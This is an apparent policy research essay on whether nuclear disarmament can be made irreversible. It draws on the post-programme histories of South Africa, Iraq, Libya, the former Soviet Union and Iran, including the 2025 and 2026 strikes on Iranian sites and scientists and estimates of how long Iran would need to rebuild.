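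Critics thought that deterrence based on the ability to build a bomb would fail when it was most needed. Michael Quinlan, a former British defence official, doubted that every government would be far-sighted enough to be deterred by a weapon nobody had yet built. Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international relations, expected states to rush to arm in case others did so first. The economist Thomas Schelling had warned in 1962 that a state which believed its opponent might rush to rearm could start a war before that happened. In 2009 he argued against abolishing nuclear weapons on similar grounds, saying that a serious crisis would set off a race to rearm.

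A small calculation shows what the winner of such a race would gain. Suppose two disarmed states both need six months to rebuild, and each would notice the other's preparations after one month. If one starts secretly, the other starts a month later and finishes a month later. In general,

months alone with the bomb = time to notice + (rival's rebuild time − own rebuild time).

In this case, the lead is 1 + (6 − 6), or one month. If the rival needed nine months, the lead would be 1 + (9 − 6), or four months. A state could use that time to issue demands or to destroy the plants its rival was using to catch up.

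Schell's argument works well in calm years, when neither state has much reason to start building a bomb, because a month's lead is worth little and the rival will soon be armed as well. In a crisis, each may fear that the other has already started and that waiting will leave it without a bomb. Schelling's argument is stronger then, and that is when a deterrent has to work. Equal rebuild times and fast detection would reduce the advantage of starting first, but they can't eliminate it.

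Fuhrmann thinks the historical record gives some reason to believe that latent powers could still deter each other in a disarmed world. But that record comes from a world with nuclear arsenals. Japan and West Germany could go without the bomb partly because the United States promised to defend them, and any potential attacker had to consider American nuclear weapons as well as any that Japan or West Germany might build. Abolition would remove that protection. Fuhrmann also accepts that latency would not be enough against an invasion that could topple a government within days.

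### Warning time

Ford (2024), in *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament*, objects to the aim of making disarmament permanent. Like Cliff and colleagues, Ford regards the difficulty of rearming as a matter of degree, and considers the word "irreversible" dishonest. Ford also doubts that a state should want to lose the option, since it might one day face a threat to its existence that it couldn't counter otherwise.

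Ford's best evidence is the American drawdown after the Cold War. The United States took thousands of warheads out of service but kept some of them intact in storage in case relations with Russia worsened. Ford argues that without this reserve, it would have cut its deployed forces more slowly or stopped sooner. This is plausible, but the reserve consisted of finished weapons, so the case is weak evidence about a state that would have to make new ones. Ford also fears that the later decline of American weapons factories encouraged Russia and China to build up their arsenals. That is a guess about their motives, and both had other reasons to want more weapons.

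The insurance has a cost for everyone else. A state that can rearm quickly feels safer, but its rivals get less warning if it does. For monitoring to be of use, other governments must be able to notice a rearmament programme and do something about it before it succeeds:

time to detect + time to agree + time for the response to work < rebuild time.

Suppose inspectors need 3 months to be sure of what they have seen, governments need another 3 to agree, and their sanctions or military measures take 12 more to work, for a total of 18 months. Mayhew and colleagues estimate that a state that kept its pit factory could rearm within a year, so the response would be too slow. If the state had also made its fissile material unusable, they estimate that rearming would take at least two years longer, so the response would be fast enough. These estimates are for building ten or more weapons, and a first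 bomb would come sooner.

The same inequality shows a difficulty in Schell's plan. If one state cheats and the other responds by rearming, and both need the same time to build a bomb, the responding state will finish later because it started later. Rearming can still threaten the cheater with retaliation afterwards, but preventing the first bomb requires a faster response, such as conventional military force.

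Whether a response comes in time depends on what inspectors watch as well as how fast they work. If a state needs 24 months to rebuild and inspectors see its first steps, the 18-month response takes effect six months before the bomb is ready. But the state might spend the first 10 months hiring retired designers and testing explosives, without touching any fissile material. If inspectors notice only what follows, the response takes effect in month 28, four months after the bomb is ready.

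The IAEA's mandate covers fissile material and related activities. Levite and Dalton point out that no international body has a formal mandate to assess warhead engineering or delivery systems. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw on ninety days' notice, which is about as long as the fastest threshold state would need to build a bomb. A disarmament agreement would therefore need its own rules for monitoring weapons staff and laboratories, and a longer notice period.

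Getting governments to agree on a response may take longest of all. Ford can't imagine Russia or China, which both have vetoes, letting the UN Security Council punish a state like Iran or North Korea today. Earlier detection doesn't help if nobody will act. Argentina and Brazil avoided this problem. Both replaced military dictatorships with democracies in the 1980s, and they set up a joint agency to account for each other's nuclear material. Each can watch the other closely, but Ford thinks the end of their rivalry did more than any inspection to keep them from building a bomb.

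## What happened to the experts in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and the former Soviet Union

South Africa is the only state that has built its own nuclear weapons and then destroyed them all. The programmes in Iraq and Libya ended before either country had a weapon. The collapse of the Soviet Union left Russia with a huge arsenal and far more nuclear workers than it could afford to pay. The table shows what happened to each part of these four programmes.

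| Case | Fissile material | Plant | Records | People | Rebuilt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Kept, under inspection | Weapon factory closed | Shredded | Dispersed | No |
| Iraq | Removed | Bombed, then dismantled | Mostly surrendered, some hidden | Kept in state jobs | No |
| Libya | None made for weapons | Shipped abroad | Handed over, but others had copies | Few with the skills | No |
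| Former Soviet Union | Mostly kept by Russia | Mostly kept by Russia | Kept | Many short of money | Russia never disarmed |

### South Africa's drawings and uranium

On 1 February 1990, de Klerk's government closed the plant that enriched uranium for South Africa's bombs, and on 26 February de Klerk confirmed in writing the order to end the programme. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a website on the history of nuclear weapons, the order required officials to take apart six finished devices and an unfinished seventh, melt down the uranium, convert the weapon factory to other work, and destroy the components and all the design and manufacturing information.

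By September 1991 staff had melted down the uranium and returned it to the state Atomic Energy Corporation, moving it at night. Armscor, the state arms company that ran the programme, at first posted military guards along the road, but stopped when nearby residents noticed them. At the factory, workers took out walls and broke up the concrete floor. One Armscor official said they wanted the room clean enough that they could plausibly deny the programme had existed.

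South Africa kept the drawings of its bombs after dismantling the weapons. Officials began destroying many of the drawings in 1992, and had shredded most of the classified documents by 24 March 1993, when de Klerk told parliament about the weapons. According to the Archive, a later government would have to repeat much of the research and development to recreate the arsenal.

It is unclear how much delay that adds. The South African devices used the simplest design, the gun type, which fires one piece of uranium into another. The three physicists at Livermore in the 1960s took about three person-years to design something more difficult. The uranium was the expensive part, and South Africa still has it, under safeguards. Inspectors found about 400 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium in 1991, almost exactly what the seven devices would have held.

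South Africa therefore resembles the hypothetical state with a hidden stock of fissile material, except that inspectors know where South Africa's stock is. Safeguards make it likely that other governments would notice if somebody took the uranium, but they don't make it harder to use.

Shredding the records also created a problem for those governments, because nobody can now check many claims about the programme. The Archive thinks much of the information about South Africa's collaboration with Israel has been lost. The Swiss cabinet also had to decide whether to destroy the Tinner files.

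### Where the South African staff went

About 400 people worked directly on South Africa's nuclear devices over the programme's 23 years, and about 230 were employed when it ended. The University of Pretoria's *Proliferation Risk Assessment of Former Nuclear Explosives/Weapons Program Personnel* (2007) reports the results of a 2004 survey that 118 of them answered. There are no comparable figures for any other disarmed state.

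Most of the staff kept their jobs at first because they were needed to dismantle the bombs. The government then tried to convert the factory to commercial work, but that failed. Layoffs began in 1991, and the factory closed in 1993. Of the people surveyed, 38% had been laid off, 31% had transferred within the state arms and nuclear companies, and 27% had resigned, some of them long before the end. About a quarter were out of work for a time. Half of those found work within six months, but a few were still unemployed after four years.

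The answers about respondents' next jobs are the most useful for judging the ability to rebuild. A quarter said their next job was directly related to their weapons work, and another 37.5% said it was somewhat related. The rest used only their basic training or nothing they had learned in the programme. Some of the old skills therefore stayed in use, but in scattered workplaces and on other products. Staff were 37 on average when they left, and someone who was 37 in 1993 is about 70 now.

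In the University of Pretoria report, only 8.5% of all respondents said when asked directly that they had left with a grudge, although those who were laid off had reason to be angry. Those laid off before April 1992 received one week's pay for each year of service. The rate later rose to two weeks' pay per year, which still came to less than four months' salary for the average employee. Almost half of those laid off thought the terms unfair. The report also classes 71% of them as "very dissatisfied", but its index lowers people's scores for being unemployed or earning less, so laid-off staff were bound to score badly.

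In March 1994 sixteen former employees announced that they would sell what they knew to the highest bidder unless they received larger payments, totalling more than $1 million. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's *South Africa* (1994), a telegram sent the next month, described the programme as "in turmoil" and the scientists as disgruntled. Armscor obtained a court order to silence the group, and the threat went no further. Some of the sixteen later said in private interviews that it had been a bluff in a pay dispute. They had an interest in playing down the threat, but no sale has come to light.

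Only four respondents reported a foreign job offer in nuclear or arms work, and that number is probably too low. The researchers had an overseas address for just one former employee, so the survey largely missed people who had emigrated, and anyone who had sold secrets was unlikely to report it in a questionnaire. The report rated the risk from former staff as moderate to high, and called it surprising that none of them was known to have helped another country get nuclear weapons.

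Johan Meyer, who was on the edge of the programme, did help the Khan network. He had worked for the state enrichment company until 1980, then set up a business that supplied piping to its plants. He later became involved with the network alongside Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges, a German and a Swiss resident of South Africa. Police arrested Wisser and Geiges in 2004 over centrifuge equipment for Libya. Both had long been associated with an engineering firm that, according to a state witness, had imported equipment for South Africa's own nuclear programme in the 1980s.

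The survey counted only people who had worked on the explosive devices as weapons staff, so it excluded all three. A program to monitor former bomb designers would have missed them too. They were valuable for their ordinary industrial skills and some experience of what an enrichment plant needs.

### Staying disarmed by choice

Pretorius explains South Africa's record mainly by politics, arguing that disarmament became harder to reverse as it went on because the order in which officials acted and announced things constrained anyone who might have undone it. The dates fit this explanation. When parliament learned of the weapons in 1993, the uranium was already under safeguards and most of the drawings were gone. Any attempt to rebuild the weapons would have had to start in public, with the country already bound by treaty not to have them.

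Later governments kept to disarmament because it served their interests and suited their principles. *Disarmament dividend*, a summary by the German research group VeSPoTec of an article by the historian Möser, describes how South Africa, which had been isolated under apartheid, gained influence, for example by helping to secure the indefinite extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995. Secretly keeping the bombs would have put the new state's legitimacy at risk. Even among the people who had built them, only 14% of those surveyed thought the country should have kept its weapons. About half said they were glad the programme had ended, though two-thirds also felt a sense of loss.

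This is a good explanation of why nobody has rebuilt the weapons, but how long it would take to rebuild them is still unknown. No South African government since 1990 has tried to find out how much of the skill is left.

### Iraq's attempt to keep its teams together

Saddam Hussein did want to keep the option of building nuclear weapons. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear programme and kept it under sanctions until it complied. The best account of what survived is the 2004 report of the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion. The report is usually called the Duelfer Report, after the team's head, Charles Duelfer.

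Iraq had less nuclear capability to lose than many people assumed. *Nuclear*, a chapter of the Iraq Survey Group's report, reports that the programme employed several thousand people in early 1991. But it had enriched only micrograms of uranium and was running a single centrifuge on a test stand. Bombing then wrecked most of the main sites. Inspectors destroyed much of what was left, including the planned weapon assembly site at Al Athir, and the highly enriched fuel for Iraq's research reactors left the country.

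Iraq's nuclear experts stayed in the country. Saddam Hussein gave an instruction to "keep nuclear scientists together" and "pool their skills". From about 1992, the government moved groups of them into state companies that did military research and production. Most of the programme's chemical engineers, for instance, went to one site. The government barred the experts from leaving their jobs or the country. In the late 1990s, when oil income resumed, it raised their pay and put new funds into university research.

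Some of this may not have been part of a plan to restart. Iraq would have needed its engineers anyway to repair war damage, and the Iraq Survey Group accepted that either motive would explain the transfers. Policy also wavered when the official who took over the military industries in 1997, who had no attachment to the former bomb-makers, abolished their extra pay.

The effort did not achieve even its own aim. The Iraq Survey Group found no concerted attempt to restart the programme and concluded that Iraq's ability to do so "progressively decayed" after 1991. The Washington Times (2004) quotes Duelfer as adding that the time Iraq would need to build a weapon tended to grow for as long as the sanctions lasted, though he gave no figure in years. To produce bomb material, Iraq would have had to redevelop its centrifuges, make thousands of them, learn to run them together and produce tonnes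 of uranium gas to feed them.

Much of the evidence comes from interviews with former officials, many of whom were in custody, feared prosecution and had strong reason to deny any activity. The searchers could check this testimony against captured documents and the sites themselves, where they found no working enrichment and no means of casting bomb parts from highly enriched uranium. It is therefore fairly certain that there was no programme. The decline in skill is harder to establish, because nobody tested what the scientists could still do.

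Khalid Ibrahim Sa'id, who had led Iraq's weapon design group before 1991, started work in 1999 on a rail gun, which uses electric current instead of explosive to fire a projectile. Several former colleagues joined him. Saddam was obsessed with shooting down the American and British aircraft patrolling Iraq, and the gun was meant for that. Some of the equipment, such as high-speed switches and flash X-rays, would also have been useful in weapons research. After several years the team could fire a 28-gram plastic projectile at 885 metres a second, roughly the speed of a rifle bullet.

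Amir al-Sa'di, formerly Saddam's scientific adviser, thought the idea of using it against aircraft was ridiculous. He told the searchers that Iraqi science had declined under sanctions, and that younger scientists couldn't tell the difference between showing that an idea worked and being able to manufacture it. The team was employed and active, but it mostly practised winning Saddam's support. Anyone with a proposal could take it to the presidency, and people who stood to gain would then press for the money.

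### Iraq's missile engineers

Iraq's missile engineers could keep working in their field because the United Nations let Iraq keep missiles with a range of up to 150 kilometres. According to the key findings published with *Regime Strategic Intent*, another chapter of the Duelfer Report, this permission kept the staff employed and left the factories largely intact. Work sped up after the inspectors left in 1998. By 2002 the army had two new types of missile, and engineers had drawn up plans for others with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres, but none of these went into production.

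Iraq employed its missile engineers and nuclear staff in the same years and under the same sanctions, so comparing them gives better evidence than most comparisons between countries. The contrast suggests that permitted work on a similar product preserves far more capability than a salary and an exit ban do. But the missile engineers also kept their plant and could watch finished missiles fly, while the nuclear staff had no fissile material and no means of making it. The effect of practice therefore can't be separated from the effect of having equipment and materials to work with.

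### The barrel in the rose garden

Some of Iraq's knowledge of enrichment survived in hidden documents. In 2003 Mahdi Obeidi, who had run Iraq's centrifuge programme, showed American officials documents and centrifuge parts that had been buried in a barrel in the rose garden behind the family house. An official quoted in The Washington Times (2003) said Obeidi had described the papers as a complete set of what Iraq would need to rebuild an enrichment programme. David Kay, a former inspector who was then advising the CIA, said that no normal international inspection would have found them.

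Accounts differ on who wanted the hidden material kept. The official in 2003 spoke of a secret high-level plan to revive the weapons programme. A year later the Iraq Survey Group judged that Obeidi, the former head of the centrifuge programme, had apparently acted alone and in violation of the regime's directives, although he maintained that the hiding had official approval. Both accounts may be partly true. In 1991 Hussein Kamel, who supervised the programme, ordered a senior scientist to keep at least one set of all the nuclear documents. Kamel defected in 1995, and Iraq then gave inspectors a large collection of papers. The regime could have first ordered the material hidden and later ordered it surrendered, while the barrel stayed where it was.

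The barrel's contents would have helped a restarted programme considerably. Iraq had copied its centrifuge designs from documents that German engineers supplied, and it never gave inspectors the full set. With the buried papers, its engineers could have skipped some of the redesign. They would still have needed a factory, thousands of machines and the skill to run them, and by 2003 most of the people who had assembled centrifuges hadn't done so for twelve years. The find is most useful as evidence of what inspection can miss, since twelve years of bombing, searches and sanctions removed nearly all the plant but left the barrel undiscovered.

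### Mistaking surviving people for a programme

Foreign governments couldn't see the decay either. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a later official inquiry, recounts that in October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and could have a weapon by the end of the decade. Their previous consensus, according to a table compiled by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, was that Iraq was doing low-level theoretical research. The table also records that the State Department disagreed with the new assessment. UN inspectors who went back in 2002 found that most of the nuclear sites had deteriorated substantially.

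The error had several causes, one of which was that a group of former bomb-makers working together in secret is easily mistaken for a bomb programme. Sa'id's team was classified, bought suspicious equipment through private contacts, and employed the former head of weapon design. A state that keeps its experts together may therefore frighten its enemies even as the experts' ability to build a weapon fades. The policy gave Saddam very little insurance, and Iraq was invaded partly because of what others believed about it.

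In an earlier report on a Washington Institute forum, *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program*, Fisher called know-how Iraq's most important remaining asset and suggested lifting sanctions only if several dozen key scientists and their families could move abroad. That would probably have set Iraq back further than searching gardens for hidden material, but it depended on the scientists wanting to leave and their host countries not wanting a bomb.

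### Libya's bought equipment

Libya had hardly any such experts to move. It announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear programme, and American and British teams removed the equipment over the following months. Libya had bought much of that equipment from the Khan network.

Cliff and colleagues describe expertise as the link between nuclear technology and a working weapon. Libya mostly lacked that expertise and could not have made the parts shown in the warhead drawings it bought. The people who understood the centrifuges were the sellers and their subcontractors, in places such as Meyer's workshop in South Africa. After the equipment was removed, Libya was left with some trained staff and an idea of whom to contact. Iraq lost more equipment in 1991 but still had thousands of people who had built some of it themselves.

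Removing the hardware took away most of Libya's capability, but the knowledge behind it was never in Libya. It stayed with the suppliers, and governments had to pursue them through the courts of several countries. A buyer without technical skills is easy to disarm, but other buyers can still go to the same suppliers.

Libya's later history has made other governments less willing to follow its example. NATO-backed forces overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011. When American officials proposed a "Libyan model" for North Korea in 2018, Pyongyang reacted with hostility, according to Peace Magazine's *Disarming Weapons of Mass Destruction*. Gaddafi's fall also ended the test of whether Libya would stay disarmed, because the state that followed was too weak to run an enrichment plant.

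### The closed cities

In the former Soviet Union, Western governments saw a different danger, which was that unpaid scientists would sell their knowledge abroad. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up the warheads on their territory, but Russia kept its arsenal, laboratories and archives, so there was little concern that the knowledge would be lost there.

Russia had far more weapons workers than South Africa. According to figures cited in the University of Pretoria report, about 750,000 people lived in Russia's ten closed "nuclear cities", and 125,000 of them worked in the weapons enterprises. The US Department of Energy promised up to $30 million through 1999, or $240 per worker, to start new businesses there, and hoped private investors would add hundreds of millions. Two American programmes also tried to persuade US companies to set up joint ventures that would employ former weapons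 experts. The International Science and Technology Center, which the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia opened in Moscow in 1994, gave weapons scientists research grants for civilian projects.

It is hard to know how many sales such schemes prevented. Counting the scientists who received grants doesn't help, because most of them would never have sold anything. South Africa had no equivalent, retrained only about one in six of the people it laid off, and still has no known case among its weapons staff. That sounds reassuring for Russia until the difference in size comes in. If a share p of former staff would sell their skills, the chance of finding no seller among 400 people is

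(1 − p)^400.

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.75%, so South Africa's clean record is compatible with a true share of up to roughly 0.75%. In a workforce of 125,000, that would be more than 900 people. The calculation is crude, since most workers in the closed cities knew nothing a foreign buyer would want and Russians may have behaved differently from South Africans. But it shows why little can be inferred about a large programme from a good result in a small one.

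According to the account that Dennis cites, a single former Soviet weapons scientist taught Iranian engineers about detonators. A programme that kept 99% of the experts at home could still have failed to prevent that transfer.

Paying scientists to stay also keeps the weapons team together. Some of the American money went to the weapons institutes themselves, so that they could switch to civilian ventures with their existing staff. Saddam tried to hold his team together with pay rises and exit bans. This side effect hardly mattered in Russia, which was keeping its weapons anyway. In a state that was supposed to be disarming, the same grants would slow the spread of knowledge abroad but shorten the rebuild time at home. A disarmament agreement would have to choose between scattering the experts, as South Africa did, and accepting a standing team in return for knowing where its members are.

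### Four cases and four motives

South Africa, Iraq and Libya each gave up a programme and none has rebuilt it, but this is weak evidence of whether they could have. South Africa did not want to. The governments of Iraq and Libya fell twelve and eight years, respectively, after their programmes ended. Saddam Hussein came closest to trying to regain the capability, but he put this off because he wanted the sanctions lifted first.

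The motives also shaped what each state did with its experts, which makes the policies hard to compare. A government that had decided against the bomb could lay people off and shred their drawings, while one that hoped to restart kept both. Nobody has measured the skills in South Africa or Iraq. If South Africa's have faded more than Iraq's had by 2003, the cause might be the dispersal, the shredding or the extra decades.

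Contrary to two common assumptions, these cases suggest that keeping the scientists does not by itself preserve the capability, and that bomb designers may not be the main channel through which knowledge escapes. Iraq held on to its scientists for twelve years by means that few other governments would use, yet its ability to build a bomb declined. The South Africans who did business with the Khan network came from the enrichment supply trade. That evidence is limited because it involves only three or four people, and a designer who sold secrets quietly would not appear in any of these records. But an inspector with a limited budget would still do well to ask for the subcontractors' names as well as the physicists'.

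## Iran: destroying plants, records and scientists

Bombs and inspectors destroyed most of Iraq's nuclear equipment, but its scientists survived. Israel and the United States have bombed Iran's nuclear plants, and Israel has also killed senior scientists and tried to destroy records. No earlier campaign went so far in attacking a state's nuclear knowledge along with its hardware. Iran's leaders had begun arranging to preserve their country's nuclear knowledge more than twenty years earlier.

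### Closing a programme without losing it

In the early 2000s Iran had a secret programme to build nuclear weapons, the Amad Plan, led by Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a Tehran warehouse and took the programme's archive, about 110,000 documents according to Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?*. David Albright's research group in Washington, the Institute for Science and International Security, has studied the captured records. Its *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* describes a set of memoranda from August and September 2003, when Amad's technical committee met over eight days to carry out an order to shrink the programme while preserving its capabilities.

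The committee discussed the place of each major weapon component in the future effort. It split the research into open and secret parts. Majid Shahriari defined open work as anything they could explain as part of something else. Masoud Alimohammadi objected that they had no such excuse for neutron research, so it would have to stay secret. Mohammad Mahdi Tehranchi insisted that the combined staff of the two parts would not shrink. He and Alimohammadi both wanted all past work documented, and Alimohammadi also wanted the good people kept in scientific posts.

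Many of these people later worked for SPND, the defence research organisation that succeeded Amad, and also held university chairs. A professor could teach the relevant physics openly and recruit the best students for secret work. Unlike South Africa's government, Iran's leaders planned to write everything down and keep their people's knowledge current.

The memoranda record intentions, and they reached the outside world through Israel, which has long argued that the programme never really ended. According to the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, American intelligence agencies and the IAEA say Iran halted its warhead work in 2003, while Israel and some experts say it secretly preserved key parts. Both could be right if Iran stopped building a weapon but kept paying the people who knew how, so that it could resume later.

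### What the 2015 deal could limit

The 2015 nuclear deal mainly covered hardware and materials. Iran accepted limits on its centrifuges and enriched uranium, along with close inspection, in return for sanctions relief. The Obama administration calculated that this lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year. The deal also restricted work on advanced centrifuges, so for a few years Iran's engineers had fewer of them to learn on.

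President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. In November 2020 assassins killed Fakhrizadeh. Parliament then passed a law requiring the government to enrich uranium to 20%, use more advanced centrifuges and reduce some inspections unless Iran got sanctions relief. *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?* (Agahi, 2026) treats this as evidence that killing an expert does not remove expertise. But it is better evidence about politics, because Fakhrizadeh worked on the weapon and the law expanded enrichment, which other people ran.

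Iran went on to enrich uranium to 60%. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, while uranium enriched to 60% contains fewer than one. Reaching 60% takes almost all the separation work needed to reach 90%, the level weapon designers prefer. In early 2023 a senior Pentagon official told Congress that Iran could produce enough material for one bomb in about 12 days.

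The engineers also gained years of practice with better machines. In March 2026, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told an interviewer that Iran had the most sophisticated and efficient centrifuge in existence and knew how to make it (New Kerala, *War Damages But Can't Erase Iran's Nuclear Know-How, Warns IAEA Chief*). That overstates Iran's position, since European enrichment companies have better centrifuges, but the engineers' experience is real. Because of this experience, a second deal with the same limits would achieve less than the first. If a new model enriches five times as fast as an old one, for example, a plant that once needed 5,000 machines needs only 1,000, and a smaller plant is quicker to build and easier to hide.

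Inspectors don't know how many centrifuges Iran made. The IAEA lost track of production in 2021, and from then until June 2025 Iran could have made more machines than it installed at its known plants, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* (2026).

### The war of June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), used satellite images to assess the three main sites. American aircraft dropped twelve of their heaviest bombs on Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, apparently aiming at its ventilation shafts. They dropped two more on the underground halls at Natanz, where Israel had already hit the power supply. Strikes on Isfahan damaged more than two dozen buildings, including those where Iran converted uranium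 ore concentrate into the gas fed into centrifuges.

The war put nearly 22,000 centrifuges out of action, by the Institute's count, reported in Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). It also destroyed the plant at Isfahan that turned enriched uranium gas into metal, a step toward making a bomb core, according to Washington Post reporters in Frontline's *Strike on Iran* (2026).

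Parts of Iran's nuclear program survived the attacks. Neither Israel nor the United States attacked Pickaxe Mountain, a new tunnel complex near Natanz that may be deeper than Fordow. At Isfahan, the United States closed the entrances to tunnels that held part of the uranium enriched to 60%, because it had no bomb that could reach the material. On 12 June, Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing started that day and they have never been inside.

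Israel killed nine scientists in their homes in the first hours of the war, and Al Majalla reports that a tenth scientist died soon afterwards. An Israeli commander told Frontline's partners that planners had picked the most valuable from a list of about 100 scientists. The bombs also killed families and neighbours. Iraj Rasooli, a microbiologist who lived three floors below Tehranchi, lost a daughter, a son-in-law and a grandson.

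Counts of the dead scientists differ. The Israeli military named 11. Israel's ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, said at least 14, and CSIS repeats his figure. The Institute listed 19 by adding eight names from Iranian media, but that total is a doubtful measure of lost expertise. One of the eight was the wife of a scientist on the Israeli list. Another was an AI specialist who may have died only because a building across the street exploded. A third, Ali Bekai Karimi, may be the same person as Ali Bakouei Ketrimi, who is on the Israeli list, because their names are so similar.

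The Institute reports that Israel also destroyed a copy of the nuclear archive in the basement of a headquarters in Tehran, apparently SPND's. Al Majalla says only that the building may have held a copy. No one outside Iran knows whether others exist. Swiss officials missed copies of the Tinner papers in their own offices, and an air force is much less able to find every copy. The committee's decision in 2003 to document everything gave Israel an archive to steal, but it also made the information harder to destroy by killing the people who had produced it.

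### Eleven senior victims

The most detailed evidence about lost skill is the Institute's profile of the eleven people on the Israeli list. Their average age was 60, and at least nine were veterans of the Amad Plan. All eleven had worked for SPND or had links to it, and six had been senior managers there.

Most of the scientists killed specialised in bomb-making. Six knew about explosives or how to set them off at many points at once. Four had worked on neutron initiators, which start the chain reaction at the right moment, and four on the instruments that record a test. At least three could simulate a weapon on a computer. Only two had worked on centrifuges, and their work was theoretical. The killings therefore removed little expertise in centrifuges, the part of the programme in which Iran had the most experience.

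The career of Saeed Borji, one of the eleven, shows how such skill reached Iran. Around 2000 he learned about detonators and explosive chambers from Vyacheslav Danilenko, a former Soviet weapons expert who lived in Iran from 1996 to 2002. This is apparently the transfer that Dennis described. If Borji had taught anyone else, his death did not stop the skill from being passed on.

At least four members of the 2003 committee have been killed. Assassins killed Alimohammadi and Shahriari in 2010, and Israeli strikes killed Tehranchi and Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, a former head of Iran's atomic agency, in June 2025. The Institute thinks Iran could absorb the six prewar killings because they were fairly isolated, but expects Iran to take far longer to recover from the later ones.

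How much Iran lost depends on what these people had been doing since 2003. If the weapons work stopped then, their practical experience was about 22 years old, and much of it had probably faded. If the work carried on in secret, they were still in practice, but so were younger colleagues, who could take over. The loss would be greatest if only a small programme had continued, with a few elderly people doing the sensitive work themselves and telling others little. The Institute believes this is what happened, arguing that only a few people in such a secretive project are likely to have known the latest developments and how the parts were meant to fit together.

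That is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about how secret projects work, not on direct evidence of who knew what. Ten of the eleven also had university posts. An expert quoted in Frontline suggested that Israel had chosen older scientists to remove the field's founders, while Iran had been pushing people to study nuclear physics for a decade or more. Two months before he was killed, Abbasi-Davani said that nuclear knowledge was spread across the country's education and research. A lecture course would have passed on the physics, but probably not how to assemble a device or work out why a test had failed.

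### The campaign of 2026

A second war began on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. The first strikes did not target the nuclear sites. On 2 March Iran said Natanz had been hit, and the attackers seem to have been trying to block its entrances.

The next day Israel announced that it had bombed Minzadehei, an underground site on the edge of Tehran. AFP's *Israel army says struck 'covert underground' nuclear site in Iran* (2026) reports that, according to Israel, scientists moved to the site after the June war and worked there in secret on a key component of a nuclear weapon. Le Monde, as cited by The Jerusalem Post, linked the site to metalwork for weapon cores.

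If Israel is right, enough of the team survived to regroup within about eight months. Israeli intelligence had also tracked them, so Iran still had the skill but could not use it safely. Israel has an obvious interest in this account, however, and the IAEA said it had seen no evidence of a structured weapons programme.

Israel also hit an apparent SPND laboratory in Tehran and buildings at Isfahan, according to FDD's *Strikes on Iranian Nuclear Sites Signal Resolve* (2026), a brief from a Washington group that supports the campaign. Later strikes stopped a heavy water plant at Khondab, which the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Security News and Member Updates Roundup, March 2026* (2026) links to a possible Iranian route to plutonium. On 28 March an airstrike killed Ali Fouladvand, SPND's head of research. He had survived a June 2025 attack that killed his wife, according to Iran International's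 *Research chief of Iran suspected nuclear weapons program killed in airstrikes* (2026). The radio station WWBL reports that SPND's head, Hossein Jabal Amelian, was also killed in 2026.

Bombs also hit universities. Press TV's *US-Israeli attacks damage 44 Iranian scientific centers* (2026) cites an official at Iran's science ministry who counted 44 damaged scientific and higher education centres and about $1.9 billion in losses. One of the centres was a laser and plasma institute at Shahid Beheshti University, where five of the eleven senior victims had been professors. Press TV's *Stronger than before* (2026) reports that the institute resumed scientific work within days of a strike on 3 April. Press TV is Iranian state media, and resuming some work requires much less than restoring a laboratory. The United States and Iran agreed a truce on 7 April.

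### Estimates that answer different questions

CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program* pointed out in July 2025 that much of the public argument about the damage mixes up separate questions. Restoring the whole programme would take much longer than making one bomb from material Iran already has. Grossi thought Iran could have a few groups of centrifuges running within months, compared with more than a hundred before the war.

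The table lists the main estimates. The American figures come from the Miami Herald's report, and the two from mid-2025 appear in the same CSIS article. *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) summarises the Institute's view. Sima Shine, a former head of research at Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, spoke at a conference covered in Ynet's *There's no single component* (2026).

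| Who | When | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence agencies | Before June 2025 | Time to make the uranium and build a bomb | About 3 to 6 months |
| US intelligence agencies | After June 2025, unchanged in May 2026 | The same | About 9 months to a year |
| James Acton and Jeffrey Lewis, nuclear policy experts | Mid-2025 | Time to build a bomb | A year |
| Israel's Atomic Energy Commission | Mid-2025 | Delay to Iran's ability to develop nuclear weapons | "Many years" |
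| The Institute | May 2026 | Chance of completing a weapon within one to two years | Low |
| Sima Shine | July 2026 | Time to weapons capability if Iran keeps its stockpile and runs advanced centrifuges | Weeks |

None of these is a breakout estimate in the strict sense. After the June war, the Institute omitted breakout estimates from its regular reports for the first time in more than 15 years. In a passage quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, it explained that it would have had to speculate about which centrifuges and how much uranium had survived.

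The sharpest disagreement is between the Institute and American intelligence. American intelligence estimated that the June war added about six months and the 2026 campaign added nothing. The officials who described the estimate said the 2026 campaign added nothing partly because American forces had concentrated on conventional targets. Analysts added that few remaining nuclear targets could be destroyed easily and safely. The Institute, which counted nine to twelve weapons-related sites hit in 2026, replied that satellite images show far too much destruction for the estimate to be right.

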